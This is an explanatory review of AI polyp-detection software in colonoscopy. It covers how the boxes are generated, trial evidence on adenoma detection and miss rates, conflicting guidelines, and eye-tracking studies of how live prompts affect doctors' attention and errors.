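# How live AI prompts in colonoscopy and endoscopy change what doctors look at and what they miss

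## How AI marks polyps during a colonoscopy and how it can change what the doctor sees

A colonoscopy examines the large bowel, or colon, with a camera. The doctor passes a flexible tube about as thick as a finger through the anus and steers it to the far end of the colon, following the camera's picture on a monitor. Channels in the tube carry air to open the bowel, water to rinse it, and instruments such as forceps. Screening mainly aims to find and remove adenomas, which are precancerous growths. Adenomas are a type of polyp, and many polyps are harmless. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual time from precancerous growth to advanced cancer at five to ten years, so doctors have a long time to prevent the disease by removing the growth.

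Computer-aided detection (CADe) software, which hospitals have been able to buy since 2019, analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) software classifies a lesion already on the screen, for example as probably precancerous or probably harmless. A prompt is any mark, sound or message that either kind of software gives during the procedure. Prompts can draw a doctor's attention to a lesion the doctor would otherwise have missed. They may also change how the doctor searches the rest of the picture, including areas with a lesion that the software has not marked.

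### Inspection during withdrawal

Doctors search for polyps mostly during withdrawal, as they slowly pull the tube back out. The colon's lining has folds, and a doctor can't see a polyp behind one without angling the camera around it. Zhang and colleagues report that guidelines recommend a withdrawal time of at least six minutes, and preferably eight or more. They also cite a Chinese multicentre study in which withdrawal took less than six minutes in 80% of procedures.

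Examination time is a crude measure because bubbles can block the doctor's view. In one study that Zhang and colleagues review, researchers therefore counted only the time with a usable view. Doctors found an adenoma in 37.5% of examinations with at least six such minutes, compared with 19.0% of the others. This is a correlation, and careful doctors probably differ from hurried ones in ways other than speed.

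Those percentages are adenoma detection rates (ADRs). A doctor's ADR is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and it is the standard measure of a doctor's quality. Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, give 25% as the minimum that European and American societies set. They also describe a study of 136 gastroenterologists whose ADRs ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. The risk of interval cancer, which appears after a clear examination and before the next one is due, was 48% lower for patients of doctors in the top fifth than for patients of doctors in the bottom fifth.

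ADR counts patients in whom a doctor finds at least one adenoma, so a doctor who finds one and overlooks three others in the same patient scores the same as a doctor who finds all four. The adenoma miss rate measures these oversights more directly. Doctors examine the same patient twice in a row, and the miss rate is the share of all the adenomas found that were found only in the second examination. Spadaccini and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 15,000 such double examinations, in which the miss rate was 26% for adenomas overall and 34% for flat ones. These figures are probably underestimates, because adenomas missed in both examinations aren't counted.

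### Out of view, or in view and unnoticed

*Detecting Deficient Coverage in Colonoscopies* (Freedman, Blau and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons a doctor can miss a polyp in a clean bowel. Either the camera never shows it, or it appears on the screen and the doctor does not notice it. An analysis of endoscopic video, cited in *Colonoscopy 3D Video Dataset with Paired Depth from 2D-3D Registration* (2022), estimated that the camera never images about 10% of the colon's surface. CADe cannot detect a polyp in that 10%. Better steering can help, as can a device on the tip of the tube that flattens the folds, or software like that of Freedman and colleagues, which estimates how much of the wall the camera has covered and prompts the doctor to go back.

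CADe addresses visible polyps that doctors overlook, either because they never look at the polyp or because they look at it without identifying it. In *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues (2023) showed still images containing 25 polyps to seven trainees and four medical students while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. Participants searched each image for 12 seconds, then marked anything suspicious. Their gaze had never settled on the polyp in 34.4% of the misses and had settled on it in the other 65.6%.

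A box could help in both cases, by drawing the doctor's eye to a neglected spot or by prompting doubt about tissue the doctor has already dismissed. The proportions can't be assumed to hold for experienced doctors, though. The participants were beginners, the images were still, and the researchers had chosen polyps that experts had nearly missed.

### From video frame to box

*A Real-Time Polyp-Detection System with Clinical Application in Colonoscopy* (Krenzer, Banck and colleagues, 2023) describes how a complete computer-aided detection (CADe) system works. Commercial products differ in detail, but its sequence of steps is typical.

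1. The software copies a frame from the endoscope's video. At 50 frames a second, a new one arrives every 20 milliseconds. It trims the black border and shrinks the image to 640 by 640 pixels.
2. A neural network processes the frame. Krenzer and colleagues had trained theirs on 506,338 images, with rectangles marking the position of any polyp.
3. For each region that resembles a polyp, the network puts out the position and size of a rectangle, together with a confidence score.
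4. The software discards every rectangle whose score falls below a set threshold. In SmartEndo, a Korean system that Ham, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, the threshold is 0.5. (A score of 0.5 need not mean that half of such rectangles contain a polyp.)
5. A filter compares rectangles across successive frames. It links those that overlap, have similar sizes and look alike, gives every rectangle in the chain the chain's average score, and drops rectangles that link to nothing.
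6. The software draws whatever survives on the monitor as a box. SmartEndo also sounds an alarm.

The filter is there because a reflection or a wrinkle can look like a polyp for a fraction of a second. In *Real-time detection of colon polyps during colonoscopy using deep learning*, a 2020 study, filtering over 13 frames cut the false-positive rate from 12.5% to 6.3%. But filtering can also delay the detection of real polyps. In one of the ten polyp videos that Krenzer and colleagues used for timing, the filter deleted an early correct detection, and they report a delay of 2.6 seconds for that polyp, long enough for a moving camera to move past it. A bubble that stays still in the picture can also get through the filter and remain marked as a polyp.

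The software has to do all this without delaying the video, because the doctor steers by it. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* (Cherubini and Ngo Dinh, 2023), written by the manufacturer's staff, explains that GI Genius, the first such product on the market, splits the incoming video into two copies. One goes straight to the monitor. The network processes the other in about 10 milliseconds, and the box appears on the next frame. On an old graphics card, however, the system of Krenzer and colleagues took about a third of a second to produce a box, and by then the polyp had mostly moved out of the boxed area.

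### What the threshold trades

A higher threshold for drawing a box reduces false alarms, which are boxes on tissue with no lesion, but leaves more real polyps unmarked. Krenzer and colleagues chose a low threshold and accepted more false alarms, reasoning that a doctor can check and dismiss a wrong box, whereas a missed polyp may be fatal.

In *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software*, Papachrysos, Smedsrud and colleagues (2025) show how large the trade-off is in commercial products. They played the same short clips from 300 colonoscopies in Oslo through several systems, two of which let the doctor choose between settings.

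| Product and setting | Polyps marked | Polyps left unmarked | Normal frames with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympus, type A | 98.7% | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| Olympus, type B | 92.0% | 8.0% | 1.7% |
| Augere, high | 89.9% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Augere, balanced | 84.9% | 15.1% | 1.2% |

Switching the Olympus product from A to B removes more than two-thirds of the false boxes but leaves about six times as many polyps unmarked. Some of the paper's authors work for Augere, whose product did not perform best.

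The column of unmarked polyps probably understates how often each product misses polyps. The clips contained polyps that the original doctor had found, plus extra ones that a CADe system had marked and experts then confirmed. The total therefore excludes any polyp that the doctor and all the systems overlooked.

Timing also matters, because a box does not help if it appears after the doctor has decided to move on. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh report that the second version of GI Genius detected 100% of the polyps in its test set by the usual standard, which counts a polyp as detected if the software boxes it in even one frame. They also report a stricter measure: in 86.5% of cases, the software had boxed the polyp by the time the average expert noticed it.

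AI misses some kinds of lesion more often than others. *REAL-Colon* (2024), a study built on full-length colonoscopy videos, shows examples in which its best network failed to mark a small, distant polyp, one partly under water and bubbles, and a large one overexposed at the edge of the image. Spadaccini and colleagues suspect that flat lesions and serrated ones (named for their saw-toothed look under the microscope) account for many of the failures, probably because the training images contain too few of them. People also find flat lesions hard to spot, so the lesions that AI leaves unmarked include many that most need a careful search by the doctor.

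### Why a live prompt differs from a mark on an X-ray

Doctors have used software that marks stored X-rays for longer than they have used AI in colonoscopy. A radiologist has the whole image from the start and can form an opinion before bringing up the software's marks, then compare the two and look again. During a colonoscopy, the box appears while the doctor is still searching, and the doctor has seconds to deal with it. Heinlein (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze*, treats this immediacy as the technique's distinctive difficulty.

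A colonoscopist produces the images while reading them, whereas an X-ray stays the same even if the radiologist reading it is distracted. Where the colonoscopist looks influences where the camera goes next, so a prompt, or the expectation of one, could affect which folds come into view at all.

Heinlein interviewed seven gastroenterologists and one AI researcher in Germany and observed eight colonoscopies, four of them with AI. The doctors described alternating between studying one patch of tissue closely and sweeping continuously over the visible wall, which one of them called a "circular gaze". An AI box encourages close study. A trainee complained that young colleagues using AI "just stare into the centre" and wait for a box to appear. This is one doctor's remark about others, and Heinlein did not measure eye movements, but it describes attention narrowing well, in which a doctor who expects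 prompts searches less of the screen or searches it less actively.

Doctors might equally search harder with the software on. Antzoulas, Mulita and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* that doctors who know the AI is running may change their technique or vigilance, without saying whether the change would be for better or worse.

### Errors that come from the aid, and loss of skill

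Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. It can lead to an omission error, in which the doctor misses something because the software did not mark it. It can also lead to a commission error, in which the doctor follows wrong advice from the software, such as by cutting out healthy tissue that it marked with a box. One head of department told Heinlein about a polyp that CADx software had classed as benign. The doctor removed it anyway, and the laboratory result confirmed that this was the right decision. Leaving it in place on the software's advice would have been a commission error.

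These definitions require that the software caused the error, which is hard to establish. Doctors also overlook polyps without any software, so a missed polyp with no box around it is an omission error only if the same doctor would have found it unaided. Nobody can know that about a single polyp, so researchers have to compare rates with and without prompts.

Deskilling is a decline in how well doctors perform without an aid, caused by using it regularly. It differs from attention narrowing, which happens while the software is running.

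A temporary drop in effort is easy to mistake for deskilling. A doctor who searches less carefully when AI boxes are available may have lost no ability, but the habit could carry over into the next examinations without AI and lower the detection rate there. One way to tell the two apart would be to switch the software off, make sure the doctors know it is off, ask for a full search, and measure detection repeatedly, since a single measurement without AI cannot distinguish them. An immediate recovery would suggest reduced effort, while detection that stayed low or recovered only after weeks of practice would suggest lost skill.

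### Why a total can hide the misses

For lesions that are visible on the screen, the number the doctor finds with AI has two parts:

**lesions found = marked lesions × share the doctor accepts + unmarked lesions × catch rate on unmarked lesions**

The catch rate on unmarked lesions is the share of them that the doctor finds anyway. Suppose 100 lesions are visible (all figures here are invented). The AI marks 90 of them and the doctor accepts 95% of those, or 85.5 lesions. Without the AI, the doctor would find 78 of the 100, including 5 of the 10 that the AI leaves unmarked.

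| Invented example | Found among the 90 marked | Found among the 10 unmarked | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 73 | 5 | 78 |
| With AI, catch rate 50% | 85.5 | 5 | 90.5 |
| With AI, catch rate 30% | 85.5 | 3 | 88.5 |

If the prompts lower the doctor's catch rate for unmarked lesions from 50% to 30%, the total found falls only from 90.5 to 88.5. The aid still looks like a clear gain over the 78 found by an unaided doctor, even though misses among the unmarked lesions rise from 5 to 7. Only the two extra misses are omission errors, because the other five would have happened anyway.

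The total changes little because the catch rate applies to so few lesions. With 10 unmarked, a fall of ten percentage points means one more missed lesion per hundred. Even if the catch rate fell to zero, the total would be 85.5, still well above 78. A trial that compared only totals would show a benefit in all of these cases.

If weaker software marked only 70 of the 100 lesions and the other rates stayed the same, a doctor who caught 50% of the unmarked lesions would find 81.5 in total. Catching 30% would bring the total to 75.5, fewer than the doctor finds alone. Lowering the threshold would make the AI mark more lesions, but the extra false alarms might lead the doctor to dismiss more of the correct boxes too.

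The formula also counts two missed lesions the same way whether they are tiny growths that would never have caused harm or large flat adenomas. ADR is an even cruder measure, because missing those lesions would not change it if the doctor found another adenoma in each of the two patients.

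## Randomised trials and routine practice: whether AI reduces missed polyps overall

In randomised trials, doctors who use computer-aided detection (CADe) find more adenomas and miss fewer. Makar, Abdelmalak and colleagues (2025) pooled 28 trials with 23,861 participants in *Use of artificial intelligence improves colonoscopy performance in adenoma detection*. With CADe, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 20% higher in relative terms and the adenoma miss rate was 55% lower. Withdrawal took only nine seconds longer on average, but doctors removed harmless tissue 39% more often.

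Relative changes don't show how many patients benefit. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives absolute figures from a larger meta-analysis of 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients.

| Pooled result | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found (ADR) | 36.7% | 44.7% |
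| Patients with at least one advanced lesion found | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with at least one harmless polyp found | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Adenomas missed at the first of two examinations | 35% | 16% |

### Which lesions account for the gain

For every 100 patients, doctors using CADe find an adenoma in eight more, but an advanced lesion in only about one more. Advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, measure at least 10 mm or have high-risk features under the microscope. Makar and colleagues found that the gain came mainly from diminutive lesions (5 mm or less) and found no significant difference for advanced adenomas.

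The larger meta-analysis is slightly more favourable. The share of patients with an advanced lesion rose by a statistically significant amount, but the average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy went from 0.12 to 0.13, which could easily be chance.

Most of the extra adenomas that doctors find with CADe are small, partly because small adenomas are so common that this would be true even if the relative gain were the same at every size. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy* (2023) cites an early meta-analysis of five trials, in which doctors using CADe found 69% more adenomas of up to 5 mm and 46% more of those above 10 mm.

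Trials in high-risk patients give less reason to expect a gain in large adenomas. Many screening programmes first test stool for hidden blood, using the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), and offer colonoscopy to people who test positive. Advanced adenomas are more common in this group, so a benefit should be easier to detect. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two trials in these patients. In an Italian trial with more than 1,000 patients, CADe raised the ADR but did not increase the detection of advanced adenomas. In CADILLAC, the largest trial in FIT-positive patients, doctors using CADe found somewhat more small lesions but did not find advanced lesions more often.

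Results are inconsistent for sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer. Makar and colleagues found a 10% relative increase in detection that could be due to chance, whereas Spadaccini and colleagues report that the 44-trial meta-analysis found a statistically significant 21% increase. The effect may depend on the product. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026), which covers 48 trials and 38,986 patients, gives relative increases of 36% for ENDO-AID and 25% for GI Genius.

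### What a tandem trial measures

Miss rates come from tandem trials, in which each patient has two colonoscopies in a row. The doctor removes every lesion found in the first, so any lesion found in the second was missed in the first.

Wallace, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on miss rate of colorectal neoplasia*, analysed 230 patients in two groups of almost equal size. One group had a colonoscopy with GI Genius and then one without it, and the other group had them in the opposite order.

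| First examination | Adenomas found first | Found only in the second | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CADe | 208 | 38 | 246 | 15% |
| Without CADe | 167 | 80 | 247 | 32% |

Other tandem trials also found that doctors missed fewer adenomas with CADe. Shao, Yan and colleagues (2022) pooled the counts from these trials in *Effects of ai-assisted colonoscopy on adenoma miss rate/adenoma detection rate*. Doctors missed 137 of 1,039 adenomas (13.2%) when the first examination used CADe and 304 of 1,054 (28.8%) when it did not. There is less evidence for any single product. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (2026) includes only one to three tandem studies of each product.

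Swapping the order makes the difference look larger than it is, because the two groups don't get equally good second examinations. Suppose (with invented figures) that each group has 100 adenomas, and that a first examination finds 80 with CADe or 70 without. After the aided examination, an unaided doctor finds 10 of the remaining 20. After the unaided examination, a doctor with CADe finds 20 of the remaining 30. Both totals are 90, so the measured miss rates are 11% and 22%, and CADe appears to halve the misses when it actually cut them by a third, from 30 to 20.

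Comparing only the first examinations avoids this problem. In the trial by Wallace and colleagues, doctors found 208 adenomas in these examinations with CADe and 167 without, about 25% more, which is still a substantial benefit.

Neither ADR nor the miss rate separately measures how often doctors find unmarked lesions. Some of the 38 adenomas that doctors missed with CADe may have stayed behind a fold. The software may have marked others that the doctor then dismissed, and others may have been in plain view with no box. The miss rate counts all of these together, so it can fall by half even if doctors become worse at finding lesions the software doesn't mark.

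### Studies that found little or no benefit

Results outside the early trials were often disappointing. *Lack of effectiveness of computer aided detection for colorectal neoplasia* (Patel, Mori and colleagues, 2024) pooled non-randomised studies. Such studies are weaker evidence than randomised trials because the examinations with and without CADe may differ in patients, doctors or dates. But several randomised trials have also found little benefit.

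Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, randomised patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. The 14 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Among the 497 patients analysed, the ADR was 38.4% with CADe and 37.7% without. The doctors found 165 adenomas with CADe and 163 without, but they found more sessile serrated lesions with CADe, 76 compared with 46.

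*Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026) reports a trial of 914 patients at five outpatient centres, in which the adenoma detection rate was 34.5% with computer-aided detection and 32.9% without it. *No Effect of Computer-Aided Diagnosis on Colonoscopic Adenoma Detection* (Zimmermann-Fraedrich, Sehner and colleagues, 2025) also found no effect in a large randomised study in everyday practice.

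The Stanford trial was pragmatic, meaning it tested CADe under ordinary working conditions. The hospital installed GI Genius and gave its 24 colonoscopists few instructions. They used the software in 97% of examinations, but detection did not improve. The trial is especially informative because researchers afterwards asked the doctors what they thought had happened.

Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, surveyed the trial's doctors before and after telling them the result, and interviewed 11 of them. Distrust doesn't explain the failure, since after using the software, 81% trusted it to detect polyps on the screen and 72% wanted it for all their colonoscopies. The 21 doctors who answered the second survey responded to possible explanations as follows.

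| Possible explanation | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The software found few polyps that doctors would have missed | 13 | 6 |
| Boxes appeared so often that doctors ignored them | 7 | 11 |
| Doctors relaxed their effort to expose the bowel wall | 6 | 12 |
| Doctors almost always judged the boxed bumps not to be polyps | 4 | 11 |

These are opinions, and the doctors were poor judges of the software's effect. Before they learned the result, 38% believed it had improved their detection rates.

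### Studies that found a benefit in routine practice

COLO-DETECT, a British randomised trial, tested the same product in routine practice and found that it increased detection of precancerous polyps (MDedge, *AI-Aided Colonoscopy’s ‘Intelligent’ Module Ups Polyp Detection*).

A much larger study followed in 2026, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) chose facilities at random to receive GI Genius. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 facilities that received it with 97 control facilities.

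At VA facilities with CADe, ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while at the others it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. The difference between those changes is 4.9 percentage points. In earlier randomised trials of GI Genius, according to Spadaccini and colleagues, ADR was 50% without the software and 55% with it. The product's benefit at the VA was therefore about as large as in the trials.

The comparison measures the effect of having CADe available, because the researchers had no record of whether a doctor switched it on in a given examination. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that about three-quarters of the doctors who answered a survey used it in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies. Consistent use might therefore have produced a larger gain. The researchers also lacked data on polyp size, so they couldn't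 tell how many of the extra adenomas were advanced. Detection of sessile serrated lesions did not improve.

That last result has more than one possible explanation. The software may have marked few serrated lesions that the doctors weren't already finding. Or it may have helped them find some while they overlooked a similar number that had no box around them, leaving the total about the same.

### Why the results differ

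Some of the trials were too small to show whether AI raises ADR. A trial needs roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 38% to 43%, which is about the size of the VA effect. Maas and colleagues had about 250, because they had planned to detect a rise from 18% to 27%. Their result is compatible with anything from a loss of 7.8 percentage points to a gain of 9.3, so it doesn't contradict the VA study. But size can't explain every negative result, since some of the other trials were much larger.

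Publication bias may have inflated the early results, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive trials. Bretthauer and colleagues rate the evidence on ADR as low-certainty partly for this reason.

Doctors in these trials also know when CADe is on, because they see the boxes, so they may search harder with it or less hard without it. Watkins and colleagues point out that the doctors in the successful trials were often experienced and often helped write the resulting papers. The team suspects that these doctors exposed more of the bowel wall when using CADe, which would raise detection even if the software spotted nothing they had overlooked.

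In a study by Sinonquel and colleagues, reviewed by Spadaccini and colleagues, a second observer could see the CADe output but the doctor performing the colonoscopy could not. This separated the effect of the software's detections from that of any change in the doctor's effort. The software's extra findings raised ADR by only 1.1 percentage points, and most of the additional lesions were adenomas under 5 mm. The gain in the 44 pooled trials was eight points, so changes in the doctors' behaviour could account for much of it. But the doctors in Sinonquel's study knew that someone was watching and may have searched unusually well, leaving the software little to add.

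The VA result suggests that the benefit does not come entirely from doctors making extra effort during a trial. The 269 doctors were doing ordinary work, and in the subset of examinations with timing data, withdrawal did not take significantly longer after CADe was introduced. However, the doctors could still have searched more carefully in the same time.

Skill is another possible explanation, because the best doctors miss fewer polyps without AI, which leaves fewer for it to add. Spadaccini and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 trials that traced much of the variation in benefit to differences in doctors' unaided ADR and in withdrawal time. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a trial of 1,356 participants, found a significant gain only among FIT-positive patients, and diminutive adenomas accounted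 for that gain. GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports a negative result from expert centres in patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer.

Doctors' skill may help explain why some trials show larger gains than others, but it doesn't reliably predict which doctors will benefit. At the VA, ADR rose by a similar amount whatever the doctor's starting rate, including among those who began above 65%. Makar and colleagues found almost the same relative gain in trials with only expert doctors as in trials overall. At Stanford, even doctors with low starting rates did not benefit.

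Watkins and colleagues consider it possible that doctors at Stanford also ignored correct boxes, since their most frequent complaint was about boxes on bubbles and other harmless things. But half of the surveyed VA doctors also thought there were too many false alarms, and their ADR still rose, so annoyance with the software need not cancel its benefit.

Less careful searching is the explanation most relevant to unmarked lesions, but nobody measured it at Stanford. The doctors with the highest starting ADRs were the most inclined to think that colleagues had relaxed. But 48% of those surveyed said CADe had made them concentrate more on exposing the whole bowel wall. Some doctors could have become less careful and others more careful, in which case the effects would partly cancel out in the average. Regular use of AI might also weaken doctors' unaided searching and lower the ADR of a trial's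 control group, which would make CADe look better than it is.

### Whether it prevents cancer

No randomised trial has yet shown whether CADe reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. Puig and Pellisé say ACCEPT, a large study still running in February 2026, could help answer this. Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reported in June 2026 that a large European trial of cancer incidence and mortality was also still under way.

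A 2026 analysis of US health records offers an early but weak sign of benefit. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, researchers compared more than 1.5 million patients from 2015–2019 with as many from 2022–2025, when AI was coming into use. Interval cancers, which appear before the next examination is due, were less common in the later period. But the researchers compared two periods rather than examinations with and without AI, so better endoscopes or training could also explain the difference. The records also seem to have captured few of the adenomas. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) gives a detection figure of 3.6% for the later period, less than a tenth of the ADR in the VA study.

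For now, estimates of the effect on cancer come from simulation. The model Bretthauer and colleagues describe covers the ten years after a colonoscopy in people aged 60 to 69.

| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without CADe | With CADe | Difference and uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
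| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

By the central estimates, about 58 more people need follow-up colonoscopies for each cancer prevented. The extra follow-up is fairly certain, but the ranges for cancers and deaths both include possible harm.

The model also relies on the questionable assumption that the observed link between doctors' ADRs and their patients' later cancers still holds when software has raised the ADR. Spadaccini and colleagues put that link at a 3% lower cancer risk for each percentage point of ADR. But doctors who reach a high ADR unaided probably also expose more of the bowel wall and recognise more flat lesions. If CADe raises ADR mainly by drawing attention to tiny adenomas, each point gained may prevent fewer cancers.

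### What the guidelines recommend

Two expert panels reached opposite conclusions from the same 44 trials and the same model. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a guideline in the *BMJ* Rapid Recommendations series, advises against routine use. Its panel judged that many patients would bear the burden of extra colonoscopies for a small and uncertain benefit.

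Bretthauer and colleagues report that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommends CADe for screening and for follow-up after polyp removal. The society's panel voted 13 to 6 in favour, giving more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer than to the burden of extra examinations. Both recommendations are formally classed as weak, meaning that well-informed patients could reasonably choose either way.

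The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) recommends neither for nor against computer-aided detection in colonoscopy. In its guideline, *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the panel accepts that CADe raises the adenoma detection rate but rates the certainty of the evidence on cancer as very low. It asks for studies of advanced adenomas and of lesions that are harder to detect, such as serrated ones. The AGA plans to revise the guideline within one to two years of publication, and says doctors should not feel obliged to use CADe in the meantime.

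Britain's health service can use five AI products for four years while it collects more evidence, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE backs five AI tools for bowel cancer screening*. NICE, which evaluates treatments for the service, wants to know whether finding more polyps improves cancer detection, and how the products affect costs and the timing of follow-up. The VA has already decided to buy CADe for all its facilities, based on its own ADR results and its survey of doctors.

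## The Würzburg eye-tracking experiment: where doctors look when AI is on

Eye-tracking can show whether doctors search the screen differently when AI is on, which the trials couldn't show by counting the adenomas doctors found. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) used eye-tracking at University Hospital Würzburg in Germany to compare how the same people watched the same video with and without CADe.

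The 21 participants, ten novices and eleven experienced endoscopy staff, each watched 29 short clips twice, three weeks apart, which gave 1,218 viewings. They saw the clips with boxes drawn by GI Genius in one session and without them in the other. Some participants began with the boxes and others without, so practice should not have favoured either condition. Everyone knew before each session whether boxes would appear.

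Seventeen of the clips contained one polyp each. The other 12 contained no polyp, but GI Genius had drawn a false box in each. The box lasted less than one second in five clips, one to three seconds in three, and more than three seconds in four. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and pressed a button when they saw a polyp.

| Median per participant | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
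| Polyps found, out of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Time from a polyp's appearance to the button press | 2.97 seconds | 2.90 seconds |
| Times a participant took normal tissue for a polyp | 4 | 6 |
| Eye travel, all clips | 248.9 cm | 232.7 cm |
| Eye travel, clips with false alarms only | 369.0 cm | 329.8 cm |

Eye travel is the distance a person's gaze moves during a clip. The figures for it come from 17 participants because the other four wore prescription glasses that interfered with the tracker. The boxes did not significantly change the number of polyps found or reaction time, but the changes in false polyp calls and eye travel were statistically significant.

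### Why the boxes did not make people faster

GI Genius boxed a polyp after a median of 1.16 seconds, well before the typical participant responded and sooner than even the six fastest. Yet participants who could see the boxes took almost as long to press the button as those who could not.

Two smaller video experiments suggest that a box draws the eyes to a polyp sooner, but only by a fraction of a second. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* (Sivananthan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes both. In one, ten endoscopists watched 50 clips, and their gaze reached the lesion after an average of 0.69 seconds with CADe and 0.85 seconds without it. In the other, nine trainee specialists watched clips on which researchers had drawn a box around every polyp, to simulate perfect software. Their gaze took 0.95 seconds to reach a polyp with the boxes and 1.53 seconds without them. With the boxes,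 it reached 93% of the polyps, compared with 81% without them.

The participants in Würzburg took about three seconds to respond, so they probably spent much of that time deciding whether the tissue was a polyp. Troya and colleagues propose that any small amount of time saved in finding the spot could easily be lost if people then spent longer checking the box. Simulated perfect software would not reveal this delay, because viewers would have no false boxes to reject.

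GI Genius and the participants were also slow to find mostly the same polyps. The software took 3.3 to 6.0 seconds to box its five slowest, and four of these were among the five that participants took longest to find unaided. The participants' median times for their own slowest five ranged from 5.8 to 19.2 seconds. During a real withdrawal, a box that takes more than 3 seconds to appear might be no help.

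Both novices and experienced staff made more false polyp calls with the AI boxes than when they watched the same tissue without them, which makes these commission errors. Boxes that stayed on the screen for more than a second led to more false calls than brief ones. During a real colonoscopy, a doctor can rinse the tissue, move closer and look again, so fewer of these mistakes would probably lead to the removal of tissue.

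### Efficient search or passive waiting

Eye travel fell by 6.5% across all clips when bounding boxes were shown, and by 10.6% in the clips with only false alarms. Troya and colleagues interpret this as reduced effort, with participants "presumably waiting for a bounding box to appear", and warn that a doctor who waits could miss a polyp the software does not mark. This is the best-known experimental evidence that AI prompts narrow attention, but the result has other possible explanations.

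One possible explanation is that people were searching more efficiently. If a box leads their eyes straight to a polyp, they have less need to look around. That could explain some of the drop in eye travel in the clips with polyps, but not the larger drop in the clips without any, where there was nothing for the software to help them find.

A more serious problem is that looking at the boxes can itself reduce eye travel. All 12 polyp-free clips contained a false box, and participants looked at it for about 44% of the time it was on screen (50% for novices and 43% for experienced staff). People's eyes move little while they inspect a box, so total eye travel would fall even if they searched just as actively whenever there was no box on screen.

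Troya and colleagues report eye travel over whole clips, which mixes attention narrowing with pauses to look at a prompt that has already appeared. To separate the two, researchers could compare eye travel only during the stretches of video in which no box was visible. They could also tell participants that the AI was on and then show them clips in which it marked nothing.

The distance a gaze travels also does not show where people looked. A gaze that circles the middle of the picture can travel as far as one that sweeps along the edges. Troya and colleagues mapped gaze on the screen only as an illustration, for one novice and one experienced participant watching a single clip.

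Median eye travel fell by 8% among experienced participants and by 3% among novices, which doesn't fit the trainee's complaint to Heinlein that it is young colleagues who stare at the centre and wait. The groups had only eight and nine people, so the difference may be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think that experience protects doctors from the change.

### Why the experiment could not detect extra misses

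If AI made people overlook unmarked polyps, this experiment would almost certainly not have shown it. Without boxes, participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps. That left almost no room for improvement and suggests that most of the polyps were conspicuous enough to notice even with a slightly less careful search.

Measuring how often doctors catch unmarked lesions also requires a test set that contains some. Troya and colleagues give no separate result for polyps that GI Genius failed to box. If GI Genius had left one of the 17 polyps unmarked, and the boxes elsewhere had lowered the catch rate on that polyp from 50% to 30%, about four fewer of the 21 participants would have found it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

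Harder clips would be more informative. Ahmad and colleagues also tested their trainees and medical students on short videos containing 39 subtle polyps that expert colonoscopists had nearly missed. Trainees found 30% of them and students 15%, while a neural network found 79.5%, leaving about eight unmarked. The participants watched without boxes, but Ahmad and colleagues recommend adding them in future studies. With clips this hard, researchers could measure how much the boxes help viewers find the polyps the network marks, and whether they make viewers miss more of the ones it doesn't.

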